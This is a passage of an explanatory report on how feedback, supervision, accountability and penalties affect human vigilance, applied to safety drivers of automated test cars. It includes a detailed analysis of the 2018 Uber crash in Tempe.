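In one experiment, students watched characters flash up for 40 milliseconds against a patterned background, roughly one a second, and had to press a key for a 0 but not for a D or a backward D. Each block lasted about a minute and a half and contained 90 characters, 15 of which were 0s. During a ten-second pause between blocks, one group saw its accuracy, while the control group saw no score.

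The first experiment had 595 participants and five blocks. In the control group, d′ fell from the first block to the last by 0.60 standard deviations of the individual changes. In the feedback group, the change was close to zero. The feedback group also detected a higher percentage of targets, by about six percentage points on average, and gave slightly fewer false alarms.

Part of the difference between the groups arose right after the first score appeared. Between the first and second blocks, d′ rose in the feedback group and fell in the control group. From the second block to the last it fell in both, by 0.27 standard deviations with feedback and 0.50 without. So the scores improved sensitivity at first and then slowed its decline, but did not stop it.

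A second experiment, with 99 people, doubled the length to ten blocks, or 18 minutes. d′ fell by 1.09 standard deviations without feedback and by 0.40 with it. People with feedback caught about 13 percentage points more targets, and the two groups did not differ in false alarms. Robison and colleagues take the slower decline as evidence against the theory that monitoring uses up a limited resource. Both groups rested for the same ten seconds, and it is hard to see how showing people a number on the screen could restore that resource.

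Feedback also slowed the usual drift towards a more conservative criterion in both experiments, the opposite of what Szalma and colleagues found. The score may help to explain the difference. It was the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, in percent. Each block had 15 targets and 75 other characters, so one more hit added 6.7 points and one more false alarm subtracted 1.3. Hits therefore counted five times as much as false alarms, which exactly offset non-targets being five times as common. As a result, a neutral criterion (c = 0) was best for the score, whereas making as few errors as possible would have required a more conservative one.

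The participants probably didn't work this out, but they would have seen their scores drop sharply after a block with several misses. A company that shows its drivers a score also sets a payoff matrix, even if no money depends on it. The percentage of correct decisions would be a terrible choice of score, because if one event in 1,000 is a failure, a driver who never takes over scores 99.9%.

Another possible explanation is that feedback reduced lapses, which would produce much the same pattern as in the second experiment. Robison and colleagues could not check this because they did not vary the strength of the targets.

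### Who benefits, and why

In their third experiment, Robison and colleagues tested two possible explanations for how feedback works. People may not notice that their performance is slipping until they see a score. In that case, they might learn to keep track of themselves, and the benefit should last after the scores stop. If the scores merely motivate people, the benefit should fade. One group therefore received feedback throughout the ten blocks, another only for the first five, and a third never.

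The feedback made no difference to any group, so the experiment could not test whether a benefit would persist. All 281 participants were students at the University of Notre Dame, which admits about 12% of its applicants, whereas those in the first two experiments came from universities that admit most of theirs. The Notre Dame students started out better at the task. They also scored 1.14 standard deviations higher than the first experiment's participants on a combined measure of reasoning, based on tests with patterns, numbers and letters.

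Feedback helped people with the lowest reasoning scores most and those with the highest scores hardly at all. Reasoning ability affected how much feedback improved sensitivity, hits and false alarms, but not how much it changed the criterion. Robison and colleagues suggest that people who reason well may already track their own performance well, and that they may need fewer reminders because they find it easier to keep the goal of the task in mind.

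The researchers thought of this analysis only after the third experiment had failed. Students at the two kinds of university may differ in other ways, and the laboratory had changed too. In the third experiment, the rule for excluding unusual scores also removed 26 people from the group given feedback in the first half, but only two from each of the other groups. This does not affect the comparison between constant feedback and none, which also showed no benefit. The link with reasoning is plausible, but it needs a new experiment designed to test it.

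The motivation ratings are weak evidence about how feedback works. In the first two experiments, participants rated their motivation only before the first block, before anyone had seen a score. In the third, they also rated it halfway through and at the end, and it fell equally in all three groups. Robison and colleagues count this against the motivational explanation, but feedback didn't improve performance in that experiment, so the ratings cannot show what happens to motivation when it does. More motivated participants did have a higher d′ in all three experiments.

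Some older work supports the idea that feedback helps people to watch their own performance. Robison and colleagues cite studies by Joel Warm and others in which people who periodically judged their own performance declined less, much as people with objective feedback did. Self-assessment would be useful in a test car, because drivers can be asked how well they have been concentrating without anyone knowing what the right answers were. But it would not correct drivers who misjudge themselves, who may need help most.

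### Where the answers could come from on the road

Genuine feedback requires somebody to know whether the car was about to fail. After a takeover, engineers could replay the recorded scene in a simulator to estimate what the software would have done, then tell the driver whether the takeover had been necessary. Some haulage firms do something similar when they review in-cab camera clips with their drivers. The safety driver would then get feedback on hits and false alarms, the two kinds that worked in the 1985 experiment.

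Feedback from replaying a drive would arrive hours or days late, and the replay would rely on guesses about how other road users would have reacted. Most of the feedback might tell drivers that they had taken over needlessly, which could teach them to wait longer. A driver who missed a failure that ended harmlessly would not hear about it unless somebody searched the recordings for such cases.

Airports can tell baggage screeners how well they are doing by planting signals of their own. Many X-ray machines for baggage use threat image projection, which inserts a prerecorded image of a weapon or another threat into the picture of a real passenger's bag. Hofer and Schwaninger explain in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* that a screener who does not respond within a set time sees a message saying that the picture contained a planted image. Another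 message confirms a detection, and a third appears when the screener reports a threat in a bag with no planted image. The idea predates its use in airports. Schwaninger and Wales trace it to Donald Broadbent, who wrote in 1964 that people had often suggested it for radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

Planting threat images gives screeners feedback that real threats are too rare to provide, but it also means they see threats more often, which could improve detection even without feedback. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites several experiments in which people who had trained with frequent signals later did better than people who had trained with rare ones, whether the later signals were frequent or rare. A higher detection rate among screeners therefore would not show how much the feedback had contributed.

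An airport also can't easily find out whether screeners catch more real weapons as a result, because it sees so few of them. It can measure how many planted images they catch, and Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues note that many airports use the system for this purpose. Poor images make the score a poor measure of performance, and chance affects it heavily when a screener has seen few images. One study in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, a thesis from the University of Basel, examines how reliable and valid such data are.

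False alarms are harder to score. When a screener reports a threat and the machine displays a message that it planted no image, the bag may still contain something that deserves a search. The machine can check reports only against the images it planted. If screeners were judged on those images alone, they could raise their scores by stopping more bags, without becoming any better at recognising a weapon.

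Planted signals also have to look real. Bergum and Lehr added 6 or 12 extra light signals an hour to the ring of lamps to keep their trainees stimulated. The extra signals were easy to tell apart from the real ones and did not improve detection of them. If anything, the men who had to respond to the extra signals did slightly worse. A dashboard light that the safety driver had to answer by pressing a button would have the same weakness. It could show that the driver was awake and looking at the dashboard, but not that the driver was judging the road.

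A better equivalent would be a staged failure of the kind that could also earn a bonus, such as a slow drift within the lane or slightly late braking for a distant queue. After a few seconds the car would correct itself and tell the driver the result. Unlike a planted image, a planted driving error could hurt someone if the monitor missed it, so the correction would have to be extremely dependable. This is easier than it sounds because the error would be planned, unlike a real failure. Still, errors mild enough to stage on a public road would resemble only the mildest real failures. More serious ones would have to be staged on a test track or in a simulator.

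Suppose that the car really needs rescuing once every 500 hours and that the company stages one error in each eight-hour shift. Counting the staged errors, failures become more than 60 times as common. For a monitor with a d′ of 3, that lowers the ideal criterion by about 1.4, a very large shift towards readiness to respond. This shift depends on drivers treating staged and real failures alike, which they will stop doing if they learn to recognise the staged ones.

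One staged error per shift gives a driver very little feedback. Robison and colleagues showed their participants about ten targets a minute. A driver who catches 84% of failures in the long run would usually catch between 14 and 20 of a month's 20 staged errors, and one who catches 69% would usually catch between 10 and 18. These ranges overlap so much that a company could learn little from a monthly score about how good a driver was, and even less about whether that driver was improving. The company could pool results across its fleet to find out, for example, whether detection gets worse late in a shift. But if it praised or warned individual drivers based on a month's score, it would often be giving them false feedback.

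Telling people only that they had missed a signal did not improve their sensitivity in either experiment that tested it separately. After missing a failure, a safety driver could instead watch a recording of the seconds before it, with a marker at the point where the car first began to go wrong. This would resemble the training with lights that Annett and Clarkson found so effective. A company could also show new drivers similarly marked recordings of past failures before their first shift.

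## Does supervision or the threat of punishment improve monitoring?

A supervisor who points out a missed signal gives feedback and also makes the monitor answerable for the miss. In the US Army's vigilance experiments of the early 1960s, visits from a superior were among the most effective measures tried. It is unclear whether fear of punishment caused the improvement, because the visits also broke up a dull watch and there is very little research on punishment by itself.

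### Visits from a colonel

Bergum and Lehr ran their fourteen experiments at Fort Bliss, Texas, with about 600 National Guard trainees, who watched the ring of red lamps from soundproof booths. In the supervision experiment, the watch lasted 135 minutes and roughly one lamp in 1,200 failed to light. Supervised men were told beforehand that a lieutenant colonel or a master sergeant would look in from time to time. Each man had about four visits. The visitor came in when no signal was due, stayed until at least one had occurred, and pointed out any that the man missed.

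The supervised men missed about 36 signals for every 100 that the unsupervised men missed. The average difference between the groups was about 1.4 standard deviations, a very large effect, though its exact size is uncertain because Bergum and Lehr describe 20 men in each group but their statistical analysis covers only 30 in total. Whether the colonel or the sergeant visited made no significant difference, but each visited only ten men, too few to detect anything but a huge difference.

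Supervision did not prevent the vigilance decrement. Detections fell in both groups between the first and second of the five periods, but only the unsupervised men got worse again in the third. Supervision may have ended the decline sooner, but the difference between the groups' patterns was not statistically significant. The evidence that supervision raised the overall detection rate is much stronger.

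Most of the benefit must have come while the men were alone. About 27 signals occurred during the watch, so if each of the four visits covered one signal, catching all four instead of missing them would have raised a man's detection rate by only 15 percentage points. The gap between the groups at the end of the watch was about 46%. The men seem to have watched more carefully because somebody had just been in or might soon come back.

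The groups differed in other ways too. The researchers had told the unsupervised men to make themselves comfortable and do whatever they liked as long as it did not interfere with the task, which was close to permission to relax. The supervisors' visits also interrupted the monotony, as Norman Mackworth's telephone message did. Bergum and Lehr reported detections but not false alarms, so the supervised men may simply have pressed the button more readily.

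In Bergum and Lehr's experiment with practice scores, reading the scores aloud before the watch made no significant difference, although they considered it subtly threatening. The experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, but it would probably have detected one as large as that of the visits. Repeated contact during the watch may therefore matter more than a warning before it.

Bergum and Lehr favoured threat as the explanation. They compared their result with a 1953 experiment by D. C. Fraser, in which people doing a long visual task made about 41% as many errors with the experimenter in the room as without. In Bergum and Lehr's own work, the figure was 69% with another trainee in the booth and 36% with visits from a superior. People therefore made fewer errors when the other person was more threatening. But three results fall into a predicted order by chance one time in six,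 and the difference between 41% and 36% means little because the two experiments used different tasks and different people.

### Working beside someone else

In three experiments, the trainees who shared a booth and could chat about anything except the signals did not have significantly better individual scores than those who worked alone. But partners' scores were strongly correlated in the two experiments that compared them, at 0.71 and 0.77. Either partners influenced each other or something about the session affected both.

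Pairs who could discuss the signals maintained a high detection rate throughout a 90-minute watch, but Bergum and Lehr gave each pair a combined score. Two people who each catch 70% of signals independently will catch 91% between them, even if neither becomes more attentive. This advantage is smaller when partners' performance is correlated. If half the pairs consist of two people who each catch 90% and half of two who each catch 50%, the average individual still catches 70%, but the average pair catches only 87%.

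Klinger (1969), in *Feedback effects and social facilitation of vigilance performance*, tested whether a partner's presence improves monitoring more when the partner can learn of the monitor's mistakes. Forty-eight male students watched a flashing light for 50 minutes and pressed a switch when a flash seemed brighter than usual. There were 20 brighter flashes. Each student did the task once alone and once beside another student, a week apart, with a screen hiding the other student's light. For half of the students, a buzzer sounded behind anyone who missed a signal, so a partner could hear it too. The table averages results across the two session orders.

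| | Misses alone, of 20 | Misses beside a partner, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| No buzzer | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Buzzer after each miss | 2.5 | 1.4 |

Having a partner clearly improved performance only when the buzzer revealed misses. Klinger concluded that people improve when others can evaluate them, not merely when they have company. However, the difference between the partner's effect with and without the buzzer did not reach the usual standard of statistical significance. The benefit was about the same in each third of the watch, so performance was higher throughout but declined about as much.

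Klinger also argued that the students had not simply become readier to respond, because those who missed more signals also tended to give more false alarms. This correlation is weak evidence. Students with poor eyesight or little interest would make more errors of both kinds even if every student responded more readily beside a partner. Comparing each student's false alarms in the two sessions would have been more informative.

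### Watching people and watching cameras

Social facilitation is the term psychologists use for the improvement people show when others are present. *Social Facilitation* (Seitchik, Brown and Harkins, 2016) reviews more than a century of research, which has found that the presence of others improves performance on simple tasks and worsens it on complex ones. Some of the earliest evidence came from the German psychiatrist Emil Kraepelin. He saw that people worked faster and more steadily when a test administrator watched them, even when nothing depended on the result, as *Socially alerted cognition evoked by a confederate's mere presence* (Steinborn, 2019) recounts.

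Claypoole and Szalma (2017), in *Examining Social Facilitation In Vigilance*, found that people gave fewer false alarms and responded faster when a supervisory figure was present. Claypoole and Szalma (2018), in *Facilitating Sustained Attention*, then separated the effects of an observer's presence and evaluation in a 24-minute task with 132 people. An observer who evaluated people's performance reduced false alarms compared with no observer, while one who was merely present brought no significant improvement. Klinger's result with partners was similar, except that the improvement was fewer misses.

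A fall in false alarms can mean greater caution, sharper detection or both, depending on what happens to hits. If a monitor's hits stay at 84% while false alarms fall from 2.3% to 0.6%, sensitivity (d′) rises from 3.0 to 3.5 and caution (c) rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The average number of false alarms also does not show whether performance declined more slowly during the watch.

Supervision reduced misses in the older experiments and false alarms in the newer ones, possibly because people avoid the mistakes others can see. The officer pointed out misses, and Klinger used a buzzer to announce them. An ordinary observer sees every key press but doesn't notice a missed signal unless someone is keeping score. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation, but if it is right, supervision could make safety drivers slower to intervene, because a manager sees needless takeovers far more easily than missed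 failures that end harmlessly.

Companies can also use technology to watch their staff, which psychologists call electronic performance monitoring. Claypoole and Szalma (2019), in *Electronic Performance Monitoring and sustained attention*, treat it as a modern form of social facilitation. Claypoole's 2018 dissertation, *Understanding Human Performance and Social Presence*, compared electronic monitoring with co-acting, in which two people do the same task independently, and found that both improved performance on a vigilance task. In a further experiment, presenting events faster made the task harder but did not change the benefit of being observed, although social facilitation usually depends on task difficulty.

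Being watched does not necessarily make work feel harder. *Independent Coactors May Improve Performance And Lower Workload* began with the prediction that a co-worker would reduce false alarms but increase workload and stress, yet its title suggests that workload fell. However, these experiments are short, and the arrangement is new to participants. Drivers who have worked under a camera for months may stop thinking about it, especially if nobody ever mentions what it has recorded.

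### Fines and buzzers

The evidence on punishing missed signals is very thin, and most of it concerns small fines. In Bergum and Lehr's experiment on cash rewards, each man earned 20 cents for every signal he caught and lost 20 cents for every one he missed. With 12 signals in the hour, he could make at most $2.40. No group faced only rewards or only fines, so the men's brief early advantage over unpaid men cannot show whether the fines added anything.

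The scheme was also flawed because false responses carried no penalty, so the men could earn the most by pressing the button at every lamp, which requires no vigilance. They evidently did not do this, since they continued to miss signals. They may have understood that the researchers wanted them to respond only to real failures, in which case the announced payoffs were not their only incentive.

Of these experiments, Klinger's use of a buzzer comes closest to punishment by noise. Across both kinds of session, students with the buzzer missed about 2.0 signals in 20, compared with 4.4 for students without it. But the buzzer also gave feedback, so it may have helped by teaching students what a bright flash looked like rather than by being unpleasant. To isolate the effect of punishment, a researcher would have to give all participants the same information about their misses and add an unpleasant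 consequence for only some participants.

Harsher penalties can also make monitors miss more. Levine's listeners detected fewer tones when both misses and false alarms were penalized more heavily. A company that punished only misses would avoid that problem but encourage needless takeovers, and neither policy would necessarily make anyone more attentive.

### Answering for an automated system's mistakes

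Automation bias is a further problem for safety drivers, because they watch a machine that is usually right. It is the tendency to rely too much on automated systems and to discount information that contradicts them. It can lead to errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the system does not flag it, or errors of commission, in which they follow the system's bad advice.

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, shows how much an automated aid can increase omissions. Eighty students did a simulated flying task in which they tracked a moving target, reported their position at points on a map and pressed a button when a gauge went into the red. Half had an automated aid that told them about these events but failed to mention six of the 100. They knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map never did. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six events,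 compared with 0.18 for students without it.

Students still performed better overall with the aid, giving about 89 correct responses out of 100 compared with 84 without it. They underestimated the aid's reliability, so blind trust did not cause the omissions. They had apparently stopped checking the instruments closely, although the signals were not hard to see. People can decide to check, so accountability has more scope to improve monitoring here than when a signal is faint.

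In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this by holding students accountable for different parts of a similar task. Students accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission than students who were not accountable for anything. Accountability for other parts of the task did not help. If the result carries over to test driving, asking drivers to justify the number of miles they cover is unlikely to make them catch more failures.

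*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* supports the same conclusion. Fifty-two students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. Those with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among students who were accountable for their performance.

The results are less encouraging for professionals. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable. In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, Burdick, Skitka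 and colleagues (1996) likewise found less bias among people who felt accountable.

Pilots already answer to airlines, regulators and their passengers, so an experimenter's request for an explanation may have added little. Students in a laboratory start with almost no accountability, so they have more room to respond to such a request. Safety drivers are more like the pilots, because they know that a crash would lead to an investigation. The pilots' result is therefore the better guide, although failing to find an effect does not prove there is none.

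In a 1999 review, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that only certain kinds of accountability lead people to think more carefully. Before they make up their minds, people need to know that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose opinion they do not know. The audience should also have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and how people reached their decision, not only about the outcome. People tend to go along with what they know the audience wants to hear, and to defend what they did if the demand for an explanation comes after they have committed themselves.

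If a manager asks a driver to explain a takeover, and the driver knows that the company wants fewer of them, the driver will probably make an excuse and wait longer before taking over next time. The manager could instead tell drivers before the shift that an experienced colleague will review a few randomly chosen minutes of it with them, including some in which they did not intervene. Even this may improve drivers' judgement more than their attention, because most of the research in the review concerned people deliberating about a decision. Wilkins, in a thesis on accountability and automation, also points out that the research mostly concerned people dealing with other people.

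Drivers asked for their account may also misremember what they saw. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots were likely to "remember" cues they had expected but that had never been present. A driver might sincerely report checking something that the recording shows was not there, and a manager could mistake an ordinary error of memory for a lie.

### Accountability and AI

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies of AI aids that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no automation bias tested experts on work that resembled their own. The survey suggests that much of the bias may come from a lack of incentive to review the AI's advice properly. But experts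 also know more about the subject, so these comparisons cannot show how much of the difference is due to motivation.

Experts are also prone to automation bias. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a randomised study in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee injuries from scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the size and persistence of this bias appear to vary with accountability, but also with the task and interface design.

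Few experiments vary accountability directly in work with AI. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* (León, Chiou and Wilkins, 2021) did so with 40 people who worked alongside an AI system, but its main result concerned how people shared resources, not how well they spotted errors. A larger experiment, *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, began in October 2025 and should run until December 2027. Participants forecast demand for a product, and the experiment varies both how far they trust an AI tool and whether they must answer for its errors.

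### What deterrence can reach

The theory of deterrence treats misconduct as a choice. A person weighs what the misconduct is worth against the penalty it is likely to bring:

expected penalty = chance of being caught × severity of the penalty

Picking up a phone at the wheel fits this description well. If dismissal would cost a driver the equivalent of $10,000 and the company catches one phone use in 1,000, the expected penalty for each use is $10. A driver who values a look at the phone at less than $10 has a reason not to look. The company can double the expected penalty by doubling either the penalty for being caught or the share of uses it catches.

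In practice, a frequent penalty is easier to take seriously than a rare one with the same expected cost. Suppose that one look at the phone in 30,000 leads to a crash that costs the driver the equivalent of $300,000. The expected cost of each look is $10, the same as for a $100 fine after one look in ten. A driver who looks ten times a day would pay the fine about once a day but would work for more than ten years, on average, before crashing, so the driver would learn what a look costs much sooner from the fines.

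This kind of deterrence may be most useful late in a watch. Drody, Pereira and colleagues (2025) describe how fading attention can lead to media multitasking, with people turning to other media more as a task goes on. A driver who doesn't intend to use a phone at nine in the morning may therefore be much more tempted by eleven. A penalty that is likely enough could counter that temptation, and so could a rule that the phone stays in a locker.

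A driver whose mind wanders unnoticed has made no such calculation, so there is no decision for a harsher penalty to change. The effect of deterrence therefore depends on why a driver is inattentive. Two drivers might each be inattentive for 20% of a shift, one spending 15% on a phone and 5% in unnoticed mind-wandering, and the other 5% on a phone and 15% in mind-wandering. A penalty that ended all phone use would raise the share of obvious failures caught from 80% to 95% for the first driver, but only to 85% for the second.

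Lapses of attention can be partly a matter of choice. People sometimes notice that their minds have wandered and carry on with the thought anyway. They also decide how late to go to bed and whether to ask for a break when they feel drowsy. The threat of punishment can influence all of these decisions, but not always for the better. If drivers who admit to drowsiness risk losing their jobs, some will keep quiet and go on driving. Some lapses are also hard to detect, because a camera can record closed eyes or a turned head but may not reveal that a driver facing the road is thinking about something else.

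### Does fear keep people trying?

The strongest reason to think that fear can do more than deter phone use is that it may keep people alert without any calculation on their part. Someone worried about an inspection may find it hard to daydream. Bergum and Lehr's supervised trainees caught more signals even when they were alone, and in the looming-loss experiment, people with some practice kept up their performance for ten minutes while $18 was at risk.

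But the supervised trainees did not necessarily fear punishment, since their visitors at most pointed out a missed signal. Klinger's students improved when a fellow student who had no power over them could hear their mistakes, and the people Kraepelin observed worked more steadily even though nothing was at stake. Wanting to do well in front of others would explain all three results. If that is the cause, a company could get much of the benefit of supervision without threatening anyone.

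Fear is also hard to keep up. The trainees had a visit about every half-hour on average and could expect another, whereas a safety driver's fear of a crash will probably fade over many quiet shifts. Fear that does last may distract the driver from the traffic with worries about the camera or the next meeting with a manager.

An experiment could separate fear from the other effects of supervision by giving every monitor the same unpredictable visits and feedback, but making only some face a real loss for poor performance. The researchers would count false alarms as well as misses. Until such an experiment is done, a company that wants to reproduce the Army's result would do best to copy the visits. A supervisor could join the car or call during a planned stop several times a shift, at unpredictable times, and go over a recent stretch of the drive with the driver.

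## What did bonuses, dismissal rules and cameras achieve at Uber before the Tempe crash?

Uber's test fleet in Tempe had a bonus scheme, a rule that drivers who handled a phone would lose their jobs, and a camera facing every driver. On 18 March 2018 one of its cars killed a pedestrian moments after its safety driver had been looking down. The case is a poor test of whether these measures work, because Uber hardly used them to check whether its drivers were paying attention.

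### The crash

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, spent 20 months investigating the Tempe crash. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes how a Volvo SUV was driving itself along Mill Avenue at 9:58 p.m., with Rafaela Vasquez in the driver's seat. Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk.

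The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each change erased its record of her movement. It detected the danger only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Because Uber's engineers had worried about false alarms, the software then delayed emergency braking for a second without alerting the driver. An alert sounded with 0.2 seconds left, and Vasquez took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

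Video from inside the car covers 31.5 minutes of movement on public roads. Vasquez spent 34% of that time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her personal phone. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and came one lap before the crash, on the same stretch of Mill Avenue. In roughly the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, seven of them for at least three seconds. The final look began about six seconds before the impact and lasted five. Tempe police separately counted 204 downward looks in 11.8 miles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Uber autonomous-SUV driver streamed ‘The Voice’ just before deadly Arizona crash* (2018).

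A television programme was streaming on Vasquez's account with a video service throughout the trip. She told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet recorded no input from her in the last 19 minutes.

The NTSB judged that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond in time. The lower figure is counted from when the car came out of a bend, and the higher one from when its sensors detected her. Both are based on the car having stopped by the time the crash happened, which is stricter than necessary. A car that starts to brake fully from 44 mph 2.1 seconds before that time stops nearly 70 feet short of the point of impact, so a driver could have waited about a second longer and still stopped before reaching her. Vasquez looked up about one second before the impact, which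 was too late even by this looser standard.

In signal-detection terms, this was a lapse, so greater readiness to take over would not have helped. The vigilance decrement does not explain the crash well, because the distraction was there from the start of the watch. The video began streaming at 9:16 p.m., about three minutes before the car reached a public road.

The NTSB attributed the distraction to automation complacency, which means monitoring a system too little, typically because it seldom fails. In *Death By Uber 4*, a critique of the investigation, Green objects that this term blames the driver's state of mind, when 72 routine laps had made a loss of vigilance inevitable. "Inevitable" seems too strong, since the route didn't force the driver to start a video before setting off, but the laps may well explain why doing so had come to seem safe.

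### The bonus

Uber based its bonus on professionalism, collaboration, and initiative or ownership, according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*. Vasquez received it for the last quarter of 2017.

A driver can do well on all three while giving little attention to the road. In Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022), a supervisor recalls that Vasquez would go to her manager's desk with suggestions and observations about the cars. A bonus for initiative rewards this kind of feedback, which was probably useful to the engineers. But the NTSB found no evidence that anyone at Uber had reviewed video of her before the crash, so the company gave her the bonus without knowing how well she monitored the car. The award is therefore not evidence either way on whether paying people for attentive monitoring would work.

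Drivers were also under pressure to cover distance. Former employees told Wired that company leaders wanted drivers to "crush miles", and by late 2017 the fleet was covering 84,000 miles a week. Drivers had no personal mileage targets, but Ryan Kelley, a driver whom Uber had dismissed, told CityLab (2018) that some managers pressed him to drive more miles and skip breaks. Uber replied that drivers were free to rest as often as they needed. Mileage is a poor measure of attention, because a driver looking at a phone covers as many miles as one watching the road until something goes wrong.

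### The dismissal rule and the cameras

Uber sorted infractions into three levels. Negligence, such as hitting a kerb, led to retraining. Serious infractions, such as speeding or running a red light, could lead to dismissal if the driver committed another within 90 days. Critical infractions, which included any physical use of a phone while operating a test vehicle, led to dismissal. Drivers had a lot to lose, because the job paid about $20 to $24 an hour with full benefits and many of them had come from cleaning or delivery work.

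In practice the penalty was less certain. Between April 2017 and February 2018 Uber caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Uber had about 400 drivers across its test sites by March 2018, so it caught about one in 20 over eleven months. Nobody knows how many others used their phones undetected.

The cameras could have raised the chance of being caught, the other term in the deterrence formula. Uber said managers checked footage at random, but it could not document how often because it recorded only the checks that found an infraction. It also told the NTSB that checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of a possible infraction. Nobody watched drivers live. One supervisor told Wired that managers had not wanted drivers to feel spied on.

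Uber therefore relied heavily on drivers to report themselves and one another. Flavio Beltran, who had designed the office poster warning drivers not to use their phones, lost his job after a colleague in a passing car saw him photograph a plane's trail. Adam Caplinger, a driver in Pittsburgh, reported himself for taking a photo at a red light on his first day alone in the car. Managers then showed him video of himself still typing after the car moved off, and dismissed him. His dismissal may have discouraged phone use, but it also showed his colleagues that reporting themselves could lead to dismissal.

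A shortage of supervisors does not fully explain the lack of checks. Tempe had 254 drivers and 16 supervisors, or about 16 drivers per supervisor. Watching one random three-minute clip of each driver every week would have taken each supervisor about 48 minutes a week. Almost any clip from Vasquez's last trip would have shown a problem. If a driver behaved like that on one shift in five, a weekly clip would have a 20% chance of showing it in any week, and about an 89% chance of showing it at least once within ten weeks.

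The footage alone would not always have shown whether Vasquez was looking at her phone or at the tablet drivers used for work, because the phone was close to the tablet and out of the camera's view. A supervisor would have had to compare her glances with the tablet's log, as the investigators later did.

### Feedback

Uber could give drivers regular feedback, because they met a supervisor for 10 to 15 minutes at the end of each shift. But Vasquez's supervisor told investigators that he had never reviewed video of her, so he could not have told her how often she looked away. Her bonus and clean disciplinary record suggested that she was doing well. Her own experience would have suggested the same, since even looking away for 26.5 seconds had caused no harm.

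Caplinger's case suggests that footage can show drivers behavior they were unaware of. He did not remember typing while the car was moving, and after seeing the video he told Wired, "My eyes did go to my phone a lot more than I realized." Uber showed him the video only when it was about to dismiss him.

Supervision in Tempe had once been more like the visits that worked so well in Bergum and Lehr's experiment. Jonathan Barentine, who oversaw training there, said that managers' regular checks, ride-alongs and improvement plans for weak performers seemed to fall away as the programme grew.

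The car could also have given Vasquez an earlier warning. Unlike a bonus or a rule, a warning can bring a driver's eyes back to the road when they are needed. Uber disabled Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before the impact, and its automatic braking alone would have prevented the collision in 17 of the 20.

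### Working alone on a familiar route

Until the autumn of 2017, two people rode in each car. The driver called out obstacles and signs, and a colleague with a laptop checked whether the software had detected them. This gave the driver a continuous task, much like the laboratory ones that require a response to every event.

Vasquez switched to working alone on 25 October 2017, about five months before the crash. Uber had installed the tablet to simplify note-taking, and it told the NTSB that using one person per car let it run more cars. It told CityLab that the second person had never been responsible for safety. But the NTSB concluded that the change had removed a safeguard and given the remaining driver more to do.

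Beltran and Caplinger both said they would not have taken their photos with a colleague in the car. As dismissed employees, they had a reason to blame company policy, but their claim fits Klinger's experiment, in which students did better when a partner could hear their mistakes. A colleague in the next seat would also have noticed a phone within minutes. Uber probably gave up its most effective way of enforcing the phone rule when it removed that colleague, and its managers were checking little footage to compensate.

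Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, an operations manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, emailed executives and lawyers urging them to put a second person back in every car. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, later argued that the company itself had become complacent, because it dropped the second person when testing seemed to be going well.

The software had also improved enough to make the job duller. In one week of March 2017, Uber's cars averaged 0.67 miles between takeovers on one loop in Tempe. At that rate, a lap of Vasquez's 11.2-mile route would have required about 17 takeovers. A former driver on the same route told CityLab that an hour or two could now pass without a takeover. Vasquez had driven the route 73 times in automated mode. On her last trip, the software returned control to her once, and she switched it back on about ten seconds later.

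Uber's instructions on when to take over were not entirely consistent. The NTSB lists taking over for any unsafe manoeuvre, such as drifting into another lane, among drivers' duties. But in describing how the car handled emergencies, it notes that Uber expected drivers to intervene only if a collision was truly imminent, and not merely because the software had misclassified something. The software did not recognise the collision with Herzberg as imminent until 1.2 seconds beforehand, and a driver who waited that long could not have reacted and stopped in time. The rule probably made little difference to Vasquez, who was looking elsewhere, but it could have delayed an attentive driver.

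### What one crash can show

Uber had a bonus, a severe penalty and a camera in every car but used none of them to keep drivers attentive, so the crash does not show that these measures fail when used for that purpose.

It cannot show that they would have succeeded, either. Regular checks might well have saved Herzberg, because Vasquez's distraction was easy to see on video and at least partly deliberate. But nobody knows how Vasquez would have responded to a warning. If Uber had caught and dismissed her, somebody else would have driven the same laps, alone, in the same car. Even a driver who obeyed the phone rule could have been daydreaming when Herzberg stepped into the road.

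A single crash also can't show how attentive the other drivers in Tempe were. Investigators examined Vasquez's glances second by second because somebody had died, but they had no comparable record for drivers whose shifts ended safely. They therefore could not tell whether she looked away more than most.

### What Uber changed

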